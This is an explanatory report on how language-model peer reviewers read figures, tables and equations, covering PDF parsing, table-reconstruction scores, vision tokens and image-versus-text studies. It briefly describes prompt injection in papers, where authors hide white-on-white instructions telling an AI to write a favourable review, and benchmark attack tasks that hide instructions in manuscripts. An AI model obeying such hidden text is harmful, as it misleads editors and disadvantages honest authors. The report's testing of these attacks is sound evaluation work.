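# How multimodal language-model reviewers read figures, tables and equations

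## What a paper contains and what an automated reviewer receives

In peer review, journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a manuscript, usually before publishing it. An automated reviewer is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or a system built on one, that does part of this work by reading a paper and producing a review, a score or a list of errors. Researchers tried to automate parts of peer review for years before chatbots. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe early programs that predicted acceptance from a paper's abstract and metadata, and later models that, from around 2023, read full manuscripts and produced credible reviews.

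The phrase "full manuscript" is imprecise because much of a paper's evidence is in plots, tables and equations, which can reach a language model intact, damaged or not at all, depending on how the file was prepared. When a model misses an error, either the evidence never reached it or it failed to check the evidence, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the model received.

### What the reviewer has to produce

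*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) splits the reviewer's job into 13 tasks and tests models on them with 240 papers from 17 fields. Five tasks follow a conference review form: a summary, strengths, weaknesses, and separate scores from 1 to 4 for soundness and presentation. In others, the model gives an overall score from 1 to 10, weighs several human reviews to accept or reject a paper, or chooses between two papers. The rest are attacks in which the testers turn a real reviewer's praise into criticism (or the reverse), or hide an instruction in the manuscript, to see whether the model goes along.

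*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of automated reviewers, describes the reviewer's duties more abstractly, as judging technical soundness, comparing the work with earlier literature, diagnosing critical errors, and giving the authors advice they can act on.

A model can probably write much of a review from a paper's prose alone. It can draw on the abstract and introduction for a summary, and it can usually point out missing baselines without examining a curve closely. Diagnosing errors this way is harder, because the evidence for an error is in a specific place, which may be a figure, table or equation.

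### What a PDF stores

An invented paper will make this concrete. Its authors compare two methods, A and B, across a range of model sizes, and they claim that A beats B at every size. The paper contains these three items:

- Table 2 gives accuracy scores. At one size A has 71.3 and B has 72.1.
- Figure 3 plots accuracy against model size. The two curves cross at 7 billion parameters, which the authors mention nowhere in the text.
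- Equation 4 is a formula for the loss, $L(N) = cN^{-\alpha}$. The exponent on the model size $N$ is negative, so loss falls as models grow.

Equation 4 is correct. The claim about A and B is false, which a human reader can see from either the table or the figure.

A PDF stores a paper as a set of drawing instructions, such as placing a character at a given position in a given font, drawing a line between two points, or painting a bitmap. The characters and their positions form the text layer, which software can read without rendering the page. Authors can tag headings and table cells, but research papers often lack these tags, and without them the file doesn't record which characters form a paragraph, a column or a cell.

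In Table 2, only its position below the letter B links the number 72.1 to method B. The minus sign and the $\alpha$ in Equation 4 are small characters placed slightly higher than their neighbours. If the authors exported Figure 3 as vector graphics, each curve is a path through points measured in page units, and the axis labels may survive as characters. If they exported it as a bitmap, it contains only pixels. Either way, the file will often contain no readable number for the accuracy of B at any model size.

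Even paragraphs are hard to extract. Basch, Qu and Gurevych (2026) needed three tools to process the papers in *ReGround*, a dataset that links reviewers' comments to parts of the reviewed papers, even though all the papers followed a standard conference template. One tool read the text layer. A second recovered paragraphs, because the team could not reliably rebuild their boundaries from the first tool's output. A third cut out the figures and tables.

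Other formats avoid some of these problems. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare them in *FMMD*, a dataset of papers and their open reviews. Plain text is easy to process but discards visual content and explicit structure. LaTeX, the typesetting source in which many scientists write, keeps structure and mathematics, but source files go missing, authors define their own macros, and compiling depends on many other files. PDF keeps the look of the final page but makes equations, tables and references hard to extract. Zhuang and colleagues could use HTML web pages because the publisher they drew on, F1000Research, puts every version of every article online in that form, whereas conference submissions usually come as PDFs.

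### The input routes

An automated reviewer can receive a paper's PDF in three forms. *Extracted text* is whatever a parser (software that turns a PDF into structured text) can recover. *Page images* are pictures of whole pages and require a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. *Hybrid input* combines extracted text with either page images or cropped figures. Gao and colleagues prepared each of their 240 papers as text alone, as text with the extracted figures and tables, and as images of every page.

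| Route | Prose | Tables | Equations | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Words kept; reading order may slip | Numbers usually kept; rows and columns only if the parser rebuilds them | Symbols mostly kept; exponents and fractions may flatten | Caption kept, axis labels sometimes; curves lost |
| Page images | Kept as pixels | Layout kept; the model must read each number | Layout kept; the model must read small signs | Curves, colours and axes kept; the model must estimate values |
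| Text with cropped figures | As extracted text | As extracted text, plus a picture if the software crops tables too | As extracted text | Curves kept wherever the software finds the figure |
| Text with page images | Both versions | Both versions | Both versions | As page images |

With the combination in the bottom row, each version can supply what the other lost, but the length of a paper limits this in practice. *Multimodal Peer Review Simulation with Actionable To-Do Recommendations for Community-Aware Manuscript Revisions (2025)* describes a system of this kind. It extracts the text, using optical character recognition (recovering characters from a picture) where necessary, and condenses long manuscripts into layered summaries to fit the model's input limit. It also renders each page as a high-resolution image and joins every four consecutive pages into one composite, so that the model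 can connect a figure with text on a neighbouring page. Both steps are sensible, but either could make the contents of Table 2 unavailable to the reviewer. A summary of the results section may well omit the 72.1, and if the model then shrinks the composite image, each page loses detail.

Extracted text and page images can differ in content as well as quality, because the text layer can contain things that are absent from the visible page. Some authors have hidden instructions in white type on a white background, telling any language model to write a favourable review. Gao and colleagues tested this on text alone and on text with figures, but not on page images, where the white type does not show.

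### Errors sorted by the evidence they need

Some errors are evident from the prose. Authors may say in one section that they used twelve datasets and name ten in another, or they may describe tuning their method on the test data. Any input format that keeps the sentences legible gives the reviewer the evidence of these errors. The false claim in the invented paper would also belong in this group if its authors had written in the discussion that B overtakes A above 7 billion parameters.

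Other errors depend on the structure of a table or an equation. The numbers 71.3 and 72.1 will very likely survive text extraction, but they contradict the claim only if 71.3 is in A's column and 72.1 is in B's. If a parser shifts the headers by one position, the reviewer may miss the real problem or report one that does not exist. When Equation 4 is flattened onto one line, its $cN^{-\alpha}$ becomes "cN−α", which reads as a subtraction, and a model might report a mistake that is not in the paper. Structural damage can therefore lower both of the usual measures of an error-finder, recall (the share of known errors that it finds) and precision (the share of its reported errors that match known ones).

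In a figure-only error, the evidence appears in a figure and nowhere in the text. The crossing curves in Figure 3 are an example, and they are also a figure-text inconsistency because they conflict with the authors' claim. A figure can also contain an error without contradicting any sentence, as when a bar chart's cropped axis exaggerates a small difference, or two panels that should show different samples contain the same photograph.

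These boundaries depend on the whole paper. If the paper includes Table 2, a reviewer working from text can refute the claim about A and B without seeing Figure 3. Without the table it can't, however capable the model is. Authors often describe their figures in the text and repeat plotted values in tables, so an experimenter who removes the figures from a paper has to check whether the same evidence appears elsewhere. The sorting also doesn't show how hard an error is to find. An error in plain prose may take a long argument to spot, while a person can see at a glance that two curves cross.

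### How much human reviewing rests on figures and tables

Basch and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In rebuttals, authors often point to a place in the paper that answers a reviewer's complaint, such as a table or a range of numbered lines. The team collected these pointers from rebuttals for papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and used a language model to match each one with the reviewer comment it answered. Human annotators accepted 96% of the matches in a sample of 100 papers. After filtering, the dataset links 10,267 comments to 16,274 pieces of evidence in 3,656 papers.

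Lines, sections, figures and tables make up nearly 90% of that evidence, and appendices about 8%. Equations, page references and footnote references make up the rest, though the shares might differ in a more mathematical field. About a quarter of the comments (25.77%) have more than one piece of evidence. Adding up the most common combinations that Basch and colleagues list shows that at least 25% of these comments involve a figure or a table, and at least 11% involve a figure.

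These numbers record what authors cited in reply, not what the reviewer was looking at. In a sample of 200 links that one annotator labelled, 63% of the replies explained or clarified something and 32% corrected the reviewer, so the reviewer had overlooked some of the cited figures. The team also dropped every link where the comment already named the item that the authors cited, about 18% of the links at that stage. This rule would exclude a reviewer who wrote "Figure 3 does not support this" and got an answer about Figure 3, so it probably makes the dependence on figures look smaller than it is. The links cover only about 15% of the passages in which reviewers raised weaknesses or made suggestions.

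Basch and colleagues also tested whether a caption can stand in for the picture. They told models that the evidence was a figure and asked them to rank the paper's figures by relevance to the comment. The best text model, using only captions, put the right figure in its top two 55% of the time. The best vision-language model, using images and captions, did so 58% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer for tables, at 60% with the image and 53% without. Because the comparison is between two different models, some of the difference may not come from the images. Identifying the relevant figure is also much easier than reading it. The caption of Figure 3, "Accuracy of A and B by model size", would be enough to identify the figure that bears on the authors' claim, but not to tell that the curves cross.

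Outside computational linguistics, Zhuang and colleagues used language models to search 26,123 reviewer reports, most of them on medical and natural science articles. They found 6,913 comments about figures, tables, layout and similar elements, or roughly one for every four reports. They also found 1,488 cases in which a reviewer had pointed out a mismatch between a figure and the text, or about one per 18 reports. Two models had to agree on each mismatch. A reviewer who checks a figure and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, but complaints of this kind are still a regular part of reviewing.

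### Text-only input is still common

The PRISM benchmark (a different work from PRISMM-Bench), published in May 2026, ran five automated reviewers on 600 recent machine learning papers. Phan and colleagues gave each system the complete text, with tables in text form, but left out the figures because, they wrote, the systems "do not yet reliably support multimodal (vision–language) understanding". That is a fair description of the five systems, which run on fairly small text models, but not of language models in general at that date. Gao and colleagues had given figures and page images to more than a dozen models the year before.

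Several automated reviewers learn from published papers and their reviews, but Zhuang and colleagues found that almost all datasets pairing the two keep only the text. Apart from their own dataset, the only exception they found was cPAPERS, which contains questions and answers about single figures, tables and equations but no complete reviews. Multimodal reviewers also appear to be rare. Wu and colleagues list 24 methods for generating reviews or parts of them and describe only one, MAMORX, as multimodal, though a second, REM-CTX, is trained to tie its comments to figures. Their table has no column for input type, so it is only a rough guide.

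Leaving the figures out also affects what a benchmark can measure. In PRISM, the reviewer with the highest recall for critical flaws, Reviewer2, found 64% of them, against 31% for human reviewers. Phan and colleagues compiled the list of flaws from the reviews themselves, pooling the criticisms made by human and automated reviewers and using a language model to remove the invalid ones. A flaw visible only in a figure could therefore enter the pool only if a human raised it or an automated reviewer guessed it. The language model also appears to have checked the criticisms against the manuscript's text alone, in which case a human's complaint about two crossing curves may have had little chance of being kept.

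## Extracting text and tables from a PDF

Before a text-only reviewer can read a paper, software has to turn the PDF's positioned characters into sentences, headings and tables. In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026) tested models that expand a human reviewer's brief judgement into a full comment, and gave the text-only models the output of PyPDF2, a library that returns plain text. Other teams use parsers that mark up structure, and models trained on the resulting collections of papers and reviews learn from whatever the parser kept. Wu and colleagues list the parsers used for several of these collections: GROBID for MOPRD, Science Parse for PeerRead, Marker for ReviewMT, MagicDoc for the CycleResearcher data and MinerU for DeepReview.

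### From positioned characters to an ordered page

Extraction usually starts with the text layer. A library such as pypdf reads the file's drawing instructions, looks up which letter each character code stands for, and uses the gaps between characters to place spaces and line breaks. Most letters come out right because the software doesn't have to recognise them from an image. The output is also repeatable, which is why Basch and colleagues chose pypdf over OCR for reading lines and captions.

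Pages with two columns are harder. The software groups characters into lines and lines into blocks, looks for the strip of white space between the columns, and reads the whole left column before the right. If it misses the strip, it joins each line on the left to the line beside it on the right.

When a figure or table interrupts a paragraph, the extracted text can put its caption between the paragraph's two halves. *olmOCR 2* (2025), a report on a vision-based parser, explains that this is a serious failure, while a caption before or after the whole paragraph does no harm. A score that counts differing characters may still give the serious failure partial credit, so the developers built their benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, from pass-or-fail tests.

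Next, the software labels the blocks, mainly by font size, bold type, numbering and position. A short bold line that begins "4.2" is probably a heading, and small type at the foot of a column is probably a footnote. GROBID, a parser for scholarly papers, labels text with models trained on annotated examples and writes the result as XML. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2026) describes a newer parser that assigns each region of the page to one of 24 categories, including chart, figure title, footnote and formula number.

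These labels affect what a reviewer can check. Suppose the 72.1 in Table 2 has a superscript 2 that points to a footnote saying B had more training data. If the software doesn't recognize the 2 as a footnote mark, the number can become 72.12, and the footnote turns up as a stray sentence elsewhere.

Scanned pages have no text layer unless someone has already run OCR on them, and neither do tables pasted in as pictures. Extracting their text requires OCR, which can drop a decimal point or confuse two digits. Many current parsers ignore the text layer and render every page as an image, which a small vision-language model transcribes. Giving the model the text layer as well may do little to improve table extraction. *dots.ocr* (2025) reports that an early version of olmOCR passed 71.0% of olmOCR-Bench's table tests when its prompt included text and positions from the PDF, and 71.4% when it had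 only the image.

A model that transcribes a page can write things that aren't on it. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a parser was trained at LlamaIndex, which sells document-parsing tools. The team had other models transcribe real pages as training material, then audited the transcriptions for faults such as corrupted numbers, invented footer numbers and printed typos that the transcribing model had corrected. Silent correction is harmless in most uses of a parser, but in peer review it prevents a reviewer who receives the corrected text from finding the error.

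Rangapur and colleagues also compare each transcription of a digital page with the text layer to check that it is complete. Anyone preparing papers for an automated reviewer could run a similar check, which should catch many missing or altered numbers. It can't catch a correct number placed in the wrong column, because the text layer doesn't record columns.

Finally, the software writes everything in a format that a language model can read, most often Markdown, which marks headings with hash signs and separates table cells with vertical bars. Standard Markdown cannot show that one cell covers two columns, so parsers such as OvisOCR3 and OCRia-1 write tables as HTML inside the Markdown. They write formulas as LaTeX.

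### Table 2 through both kinds of software

Table 2 of the invented paper, in full, gives validation and test accuracy for both methods at three model sizes. The printed version has two header rows. In the upper row, A and B are spanning headers, each stretching over two columns, and in the lower row the labels "Val." and "Test" appear twice. With the two header rows merged into one, the table reads:

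| Size | A, Val. | A, Test | B, Val. | B, Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8 | 61.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| 3B | 67.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| 13B | 72.6 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 |

The authors claim that A beats B at every size, and the last row refutes them. Plain extraction with pypdf would return something like this:

```
Size A B
Val. Test Val. Test
1B 62.8 61.9 60.1 59.4
3B 67.5 66.4 66.0 65.2
13B 72.6 71.3 73.0 72.1
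```

The extracted text keeps every number. A capable model can probably work out that two methods and four columns mean two columns each, and it can then find the error. But it is still guessing, and an empty cell can make it guess wrong. If A had no validation score at 13B, the last line would read "13B 71.3 73.0 72.1", with nothing to show which column is empty. A model that fills the columns from the left would take 73.0 as A's test score and 72.1 as B's validation score, and conclude that A is ahead.

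A structured parser tries to recover the table's grid. A rule-based parser groups numbers at the same height into rows and numbers at the same horizontal position into columns, using any ruled lines as a guide. A vision-based parser writes out the grid directly from the image. Both have difficulty with headers that span several columns. A header centred over two columns sits above the gap between them, so the software has to infer how far it extends, perhaps from a short line underneath. HTML records the span in the `colspan` attribute, where a value of 2 means that the cell covers two columns.

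Suppose the parser leaves that attribute out. Each letter now covers one column, and both letters land over scores that belong to A:

| Size | A, Val. | B, Test | Val. | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8 | 61.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| 3B | 67.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| 13B | 72.6 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 |

The column headed B contains A's test scores, which are lower than A's validation scores in every row. A model that compares the two labelled columns will conclude that A beats B at all three sizes, so the damaged table supports the authors' false claim. A careful model might notice that two columns have no method name, but it would need some reason to distrust the table.

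The same damage can also cause a false alarm. If the authors had correctly written that B leads at 13B, a reviewer who read 72.6 for A and 71.3 for B would report a contradiction that isn't in the paper.

Transcription can break a table in many ways. Rangapur and colleagues' audit has 25 rules for tables alone. They cover values in the wrong row, neighbouring tables mixed together, long tables that stop early, and header rows that are flattened, dropped or made up.

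### Scoring a reconstructed table

The usual measure of a rebuilt table is TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity). It treats a table as a tree, with the table at the root, the rows as branches and the cells as leaves. The edit distance between two trees is the cost of the cheapest series of changes that turns one into the other, and

$$\text{TEDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(T_a, T_b)}{\max(|T_a|, |T_b|)}$$

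where $T_a$ is the parser's table, $T_b$ is the correct one, and $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree. A perfect copy scores 1. Adding or deleting a node costs 1, and so does changing the number of rows or columns that a cell covers. Changing the text of a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it differs. Benchmarks often report a second score, TEDS-S, which, as *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) notes, ignores the text in the cells.

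Table 2 has 28 nodes: the table, 5 rows and 22 cells. Losing `colspan` on A and B adds a penalty of 2, so the damaged table still scores $1 - 2/28$, or 0.93, even though it now supports a false claim.

Another parser might make no real mistake but encode the "Size" header differently. In the reference, this header is one cell, two rows tall, and the parser writes it as an ordinary cell with an empty one beneath it. This also adds 2 to the edit distance, one for the height and one for the extra cell. The score is $1 - 2/29$, again 0.93, so TEDS can't distinguish this harmless difference from an error that reverses the result.

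The score is even more misleading for longer tables. If Table 2 covered twelve model sizes, losing the two spans would mislabel every row, but the score would rise to 0.98 because the tree would have more nodes and the same two errors.

*Falcon Perception* (2026) says its parser trails its rivals partly because of the encoding problem, since tables that look identical can have different HTML. The "Size" header shows that this can be true, though it is also a convenient explanation for a weaker result.

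A pass-or-fail test is closer to what a reviewer needs because it can check whether a value such as 72.1 is under the right heading. olmOCR-Bench has 7,010 of these tests on 1,403 pages, including tests of tables, formulas and reading order. Each test checks one detail, so a table can pass all its tests and still have an error in a cell that no test covers.

### What current parsers score

*OmniDocBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark that parser developers now cite most often. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages from ten document types, including a new subset of pages with complicated structure, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). The table below adds results from four other benchmarks, including one from *Youtu-Parsing* (2026).

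| Benchmark | Measure | Results for tables | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | TEDS × 100 | OvisOCR3 95.2; Xiaomi-OCR-0 95.1; PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 94.8; MinerU2.5-Pro 93.4 | *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* |
| ParseBench | Table-structure score, 0 to 1 | OCRia-1 0.92; Chandra-OCR-2 0.89; Mistral OCR 4.1 0.74; olmOCR-2 0.73 | Rangapur and colleagues |
| PulseBench-Tab | Tables reproduced perfectly | OCRia-1 485 of 1,820; next best 431 | Rangapur and colleagues |
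| olmOCR-Bench | Table tests passed | Youtu-Parsing 89% | *Youtu-Parsing* |
| olmOCR-Bench | Table tests passed | Early olmOCR 71%; MinerU 61%; Marker 58% | *dots.ocr* |
| CrossTabBench | TEDS × 100, tables split between pages | MinerU2.5-Pro 41.0; Logics-Parsing-V3 26.1; PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 24.2 | *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* |

Developers reported all of these results, usually to support their own parser. Small gaps between scores mean little. The top two systems on OmniDocBench differ by 0.05 points, far less than the score on a single table would drop if one header were encoded differently. The reference answers also contain mistakes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) audits failed olmOCR-Bench tests and attributes some of the failures to the benchmark or to ambiguous annotation.

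The PulseBench-Tab row is probably the most useful for judging an automated reviewer. OCRia-1's median score there is 0.95, in line with the best results on OmniDocBench, but it reproduces only 27% of the tables perfectly. The set covers nine languages, and clean conference PDFs in English may well be easier. Many of the imperfect tables will have only trivial faults. Even so, a score around 0.95 can mean that most tables contain a fault, and nobody knows in advance which faults will affect a comparison that the authors rely on.

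Older parsers also matter because their output remains in training data. Marker and MinerU, which parsed the papers for ReviewMT and DeepReview, failed about two in five table tests in the *dots.ocr* comparison. The dataset builders may have used other versions, so this failure rate only roughly indicates how many tables in those datasets have faults.

Parsers also struggle with tables that run over two pages. OvisOCR3's developers built a benchmark called CrossTabBench, on which three rival parsers scored between 24 and 41. The three detected only 28% to 43% of the continuations. They scored 83 to 91 on MPDocBench-Parse, which tests tables cut by a page break but doesn't first require parsers to detect the continuation. Apparently they can read the cells but often don't join the two halves. If the second page doesn't repeat the header row, a reviewer working from the output gets a block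 of numbers with no method names.

### From a parser error to a wrong review

Rangapur and colleagues argue that parsing mistakes are harmful because the programs that use a parser's output receive nothing else and so cannot correct it. Their example, like the one above, is a value under the wrong column header. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but they sell parsing tools, and they cite other work for this point instead of measuring the effect.

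A clean test of how parsing affects reviews would pass the same papers through two parsers, give both versions to one reviewer, and count the known errors it found in each. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest are Lu and colleagues' experiments, which gave some models PyPDF2 text and others page images. Without human guidance, the two vision versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, predicted a soundness score within half a point of the human reviewer's for 72% and 65% of the reviews. The four text-only Qwen3 models did so for 60% to 82%.

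The input format therefore made no difference that stood out from the differences between models. This is weak evidence about how well models read tables, because a model can reach a reasonable soundness score from the prose, and the experiment wasn't designed to show whether it had read any cell correctly. For now, the claim that a misplaced header leads to a missed error rests mostly on reasoning from examples like Table 2.

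### What happens to the figures

Plain text extraction drops a figure's image but may keep its labels. If Figure 3 is a vector graphic, for example, pypdf may return "60 65 70 75", "1B 3B 7B 13B" and "A B" in the middle of the text. A model could mistake the first group, which comes from the vertical axis, for a row of results.

Structured parsers often leave a placeholder in place of a figure. OvisOCR3, in its standard parsing mode, writes an image tag whose file name records the figure's coordinates on the page. Someone still has to crop that region and send it to a model that accepts images. A text-only reviewer receives only the file name and can't use it to check a curve.

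Other software saves each figure as a separate image. PDFFigures 2.0, which Basch and colleagues used, finds figures by analysing the page layout, including the empty space between blocks of text. Wu and colleagues' paper-reading system, MMAPIS, combines these images with text and formulas from another parser, Nougat. A figure that the software fails to find never reaches the reviewer, and such failures are common enough to matter. OvisOCR3 scored 91 out of 100 for locating figures on 182 test pages assembled by its developers, using a measure that combines recall and precision. Five other specialised parsers scored between 48 and 85.

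Some recent parsers convert figures into words or numbers. OCRia-1 converts a chart into a table of its data points, and scored 0.85 on ParseBench's chart tests. Of the eight other systems, the best scored 0.66 and four scored 0.15 or less. OvisOCR3 has a separate mode for describing figures, and another language model gave its descriptions an average of 6.9 out of 10. A description of Figure 3 as "two rising curves comparing A and B" would be accurate but would omit the crossing, which is the only thing a reviewer needs from the figure.

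Text extraction usually preserves the words about a figure, even when it loses the picture. The extracted text of the invented paper still has Figure 3's caption, and probably a sentence in the results section such as "Figure 3 shows that A outperforms B at every size". A model can use these to write that Figure 3 gives convincing evidence for A, and the comment will read as if the model had examined the plot. The comment will also repeat the authors' mistake, because the model has only their description of the figure.

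## Reading rendered pages with a vision-language model

A page image preserves the curves in Figure 3 and keeps the 72.1 in Table 2 under the letter B, but the model has to read every word, digit and minus sign from pixels. Its accuracy depends partly on how many pixels each one covers.

### From a PDF page to vision tokens

Software first renders the page, which means carrying out the PDF's drawing instructions on a grid of pixels. Because a point is 1/72 of an inch, type of size $s$ points has a height in pixels of

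$$h = \frac{s \times R}{72}$$

at a resolution of $R$ dots per inch. LaTeX normally sets subscripts and superscripts in 7-point type when the main text is 10-point, so at 300 dots per inch the exponent in Equation 4 gets type about 29 pixels tall. Vector figures also become sharper at higher resolution. A figure that the authors pasted in as a small bitmap does not, because rendering can only enlarge the pixels it already has.

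A US letter page rendered at 300 dots per inch has 8.4 million pixels, more than many vision-language models accept, so it must be shrunk. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), which trained models to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, limited each page to 1,003,520 pixels. For a US letter page, that is roughly 868 × 1120 pixels, or about 102 dots per inch. Rendering at 300 dots per inch first makes little difference, because the shrinking discards the extra detail.

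The model then divides the image into square patches and turns each one into a vision token. In Qwen2.5-VL, the open model family that Konan and colleagues used, one token covers 28 × 28 pixels. An image of 868 × 1120 pixels therefore has 31 columns and 40 rows of patches, or 1,240 tokens, in line with the count Konan and colleagues report for a page.

A vision token is a list of numbers, like the list that represents a piece of a word inside a language model. A component called the vision encoder computes it from the colours in the patch and from the rest of the image, and a small network converts the result into the language model's format. The language model receives the vision tokens in one sequence with the prompt's tokens. It has no access to the pixels, so it cannot retrieve a detail that the encoder did not record.

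To write each word of its answer, the language model "attends" to this sequence: it gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. In a standard attention layer, the weight on token $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is a vector computed at the position where the model is writing, $k_i$ is a vector computed from token $i$, and $d$ is the length of both vectors. The weights add up to 1. A ten-page paper supplies about 12,400 vision tokens, and the exponent in Equation 4 occupies one or two of them. To check the exponent, the model has to put enough weight on those two.

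### What compression does to small print

On an 868 × 1120 pixel page, each patch covers a square of paper about 20 points on each side. The square is nearly two lines of text high and about four characters wide, so a token in the middle of a paragraph has to encode around seven characters.

Konan and colleagues also tried tiling ten pages into a single image of 2380 × 1512 pixels. At one token per 28 × 28 pixel patch, the image needs 85 × 54 = 4,590 tokens, 63% fewer than the roughly 12,420 needed for separate pages.

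Each page in the tiled image gets about 360,000 pixels. At its original aspect ratio, it has at most 0.86 pixels per point, compared with 1.42 when the page is a separate image. In two rows of five, the simplest arrangement, each page is 476 pixels wide and has 0.78 pixels per point. The ranges below cover both values. The digit heights are smaller than the type size because the type size includes space above and below the characters.

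| | Separate pages | Ten pages in one image |
|---|---|---|
| Vision tokens for ten pages | About 12,420 | 4,590 |
| Height of 7-point type | 9.9 pixels | 5.4 to 6.0 pixels |
| Height of a 7-point digit | About 6.4 pixels | 3.5 to 3.9 pixels |
| Text that the model can transcribe | About 80% | About 30% |

Even the smallest pixel fonts generally use five rows of pixels to tell the ten digits apart. Shades of grey add some information, but a model reading a 7-point subscript in the tiled image is probably guessing. The minus sign in Equation 4's exponent is even harder to read, because its stroke is only about a third of a point thick. It becomes a grey line half a pixel thick when the page is a separate image, and about a quarter of a pixel thick in the tiled image. A model that misses it will read a formula in which loss rises with model size.

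For the transcription figures in the last row, Konan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, before they trained it further, to copy out the text of each input. They compared the result with a parser's output, so some of the missing 20% on separate pages may be formatting differences or parser mistakes. The fall to 30% is too large to explain this way. Yet acceptance predictions were only 2.2 percentage points less accurate with the tiled image, so a model can judge a whole paper almost as well when it can no longer read most of the words.

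Figures lose detail too. Suppose Figure 3 is 120 points tall on paper and its vertical axis spans 20 percentage points of accuracy. At 13 billion parameters, the curves are 0.8 percentage points apart, which is 4.8 points on paper. This gap is 7 pixels when the page is a separate image and about 4 in the tiled image. In both cases, the curves will often fall inside the same patch, so a single token must encode which colour is on top.

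Models also differ widely in how many tokens they use for a page. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Found but Not Read* that a page of 512 × 512 pixels takes from 267 tokens in Qwen3-VL to 3,708 in LLaVA-OneVision. High counts quickly fill a model's input limit, so to fit 16 pages into the two models with the highest counts, they had to turn off image splitting or cap the number of pixels.

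### The same content as text and as pixels

Even when image resolution is sufficient, a model can answer worse from an image than from text. Direct comparisons have produced results that seem at first to conflict. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions in both forms. Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues (2026), in *IRPAPERS*, asked questions about research papers and supplied either page images or transcriptions of the same pages. Xia and colleagues always supplied the page images and tested the effect of adding extracted text.

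| Test | Images only | Text only | Images plus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 31% | 94% | – |
| Whole research papers, Qwen3-VL-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 71% | 53% | – |
| Five retrieved pages (Shorten and colleagues) | 71% | 82% | – |
| Sixteen retrieved pages, one relevant passage, Qwen3-VL-2B (Xia and colleagues) | 35% | – | 51% with OCR; 69% with exact text |

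For the arithmetic problems, Sun and colleagues printed each question in black on a white image of 1280 × 720 pixels. The model could read the numbers, so misreading does not explain the drop to 31%. When the researchers had it transcribe each image first and then gave it the transcription as a new question, it solved 95%.

Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out less of its working when the question came as an image. Its answers averaged 32 characters for images and 618 for text. Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the wrong answers to text and 16.7% of those to images, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge were nearly the same.

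They then trained the model on its own worked solutions from the text version, paired with the images, and its score on images rose from 31% to 93%. They left the vision encoder unchanged, so its output must already have contained the information the model needed. This is strong evidence that image input had suppressed the step-by-step working. However, short problems in ordinary type are much easier to read than a page of equations, so the result doesn't show that models can read 7-point subscripts.

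The drop also doesn't occur in every model. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the comparison, solved 96% of the arithmetic problems from text and 97% from images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% from text and 95% when the whole prompt was in the image, but only 4% when the problem was in the image and the instruction came as text. Reading ability can't explain that difference. The prompts told models to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags, and some models may have treated this as an instruction to skip the working. When a model reviews page images, the prompt should therefore ask for the working explicitly, for example by having the model write out each pair of scores in Table 2 before it judges the claim.

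Whole papers gave the opposite result. Sun and colleagues tested five models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles, after removing the questions that depend on figures or tables. All five models scored higher with images of the PDF pages than with the text, by 10 to 34 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because real PDF pages resemble the documents in the models' training data. In support, they found that the models scored lower on plain renderings of the same text than on the real pages.

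That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The page images still contained the tables and figures, which sometimes repeat an answer found in the prose. GPT-5.2 also scored 52% from the text, which is low for a model of its strength, so the text version may have had a defect. The QASPER results show that page images can work well for questions about papers, but they are weaker evidence that images work better than good text.

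The appearance of the text also affects how models answer. In Sun and colleagues' tests, changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, mostly because of a handwriting font that journals don't use. Most models lost little accuracy at half the original resolution but much more below it. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and found that they gave inconsistent answers to text and image versions of the same content, even when they had transcribed the image correctly. Text colour, resolution and the number of vision tokens affected the results, but font did not. The two studies may disagree about fonts because Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, while van Sprang and colleagues measured agreement between formats.

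Overall transcription quality also poorly predicted how well a model answered from an image. Sun and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.238 between the two. They suggest that errors in a few critical characters, such as operators, may matter more than the total number of errors.

### Finding the evidence among many pages

Shorten and colleagues at the database company Weaviate collected 3,230 pages from 166 papers on information retrieval. With the help of a language model, they wrote 180 questions, each about a detail on one page. A search system then retrieved the most relevant pages, as images or as text, and a model answered from them.

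GPT-4.1 made the transcriptions from the same page images, so the advantage of text in this test can't come from information missing from the images. As with the arithmetic problems, answering from a transcription worked better than reading and answering in one step.

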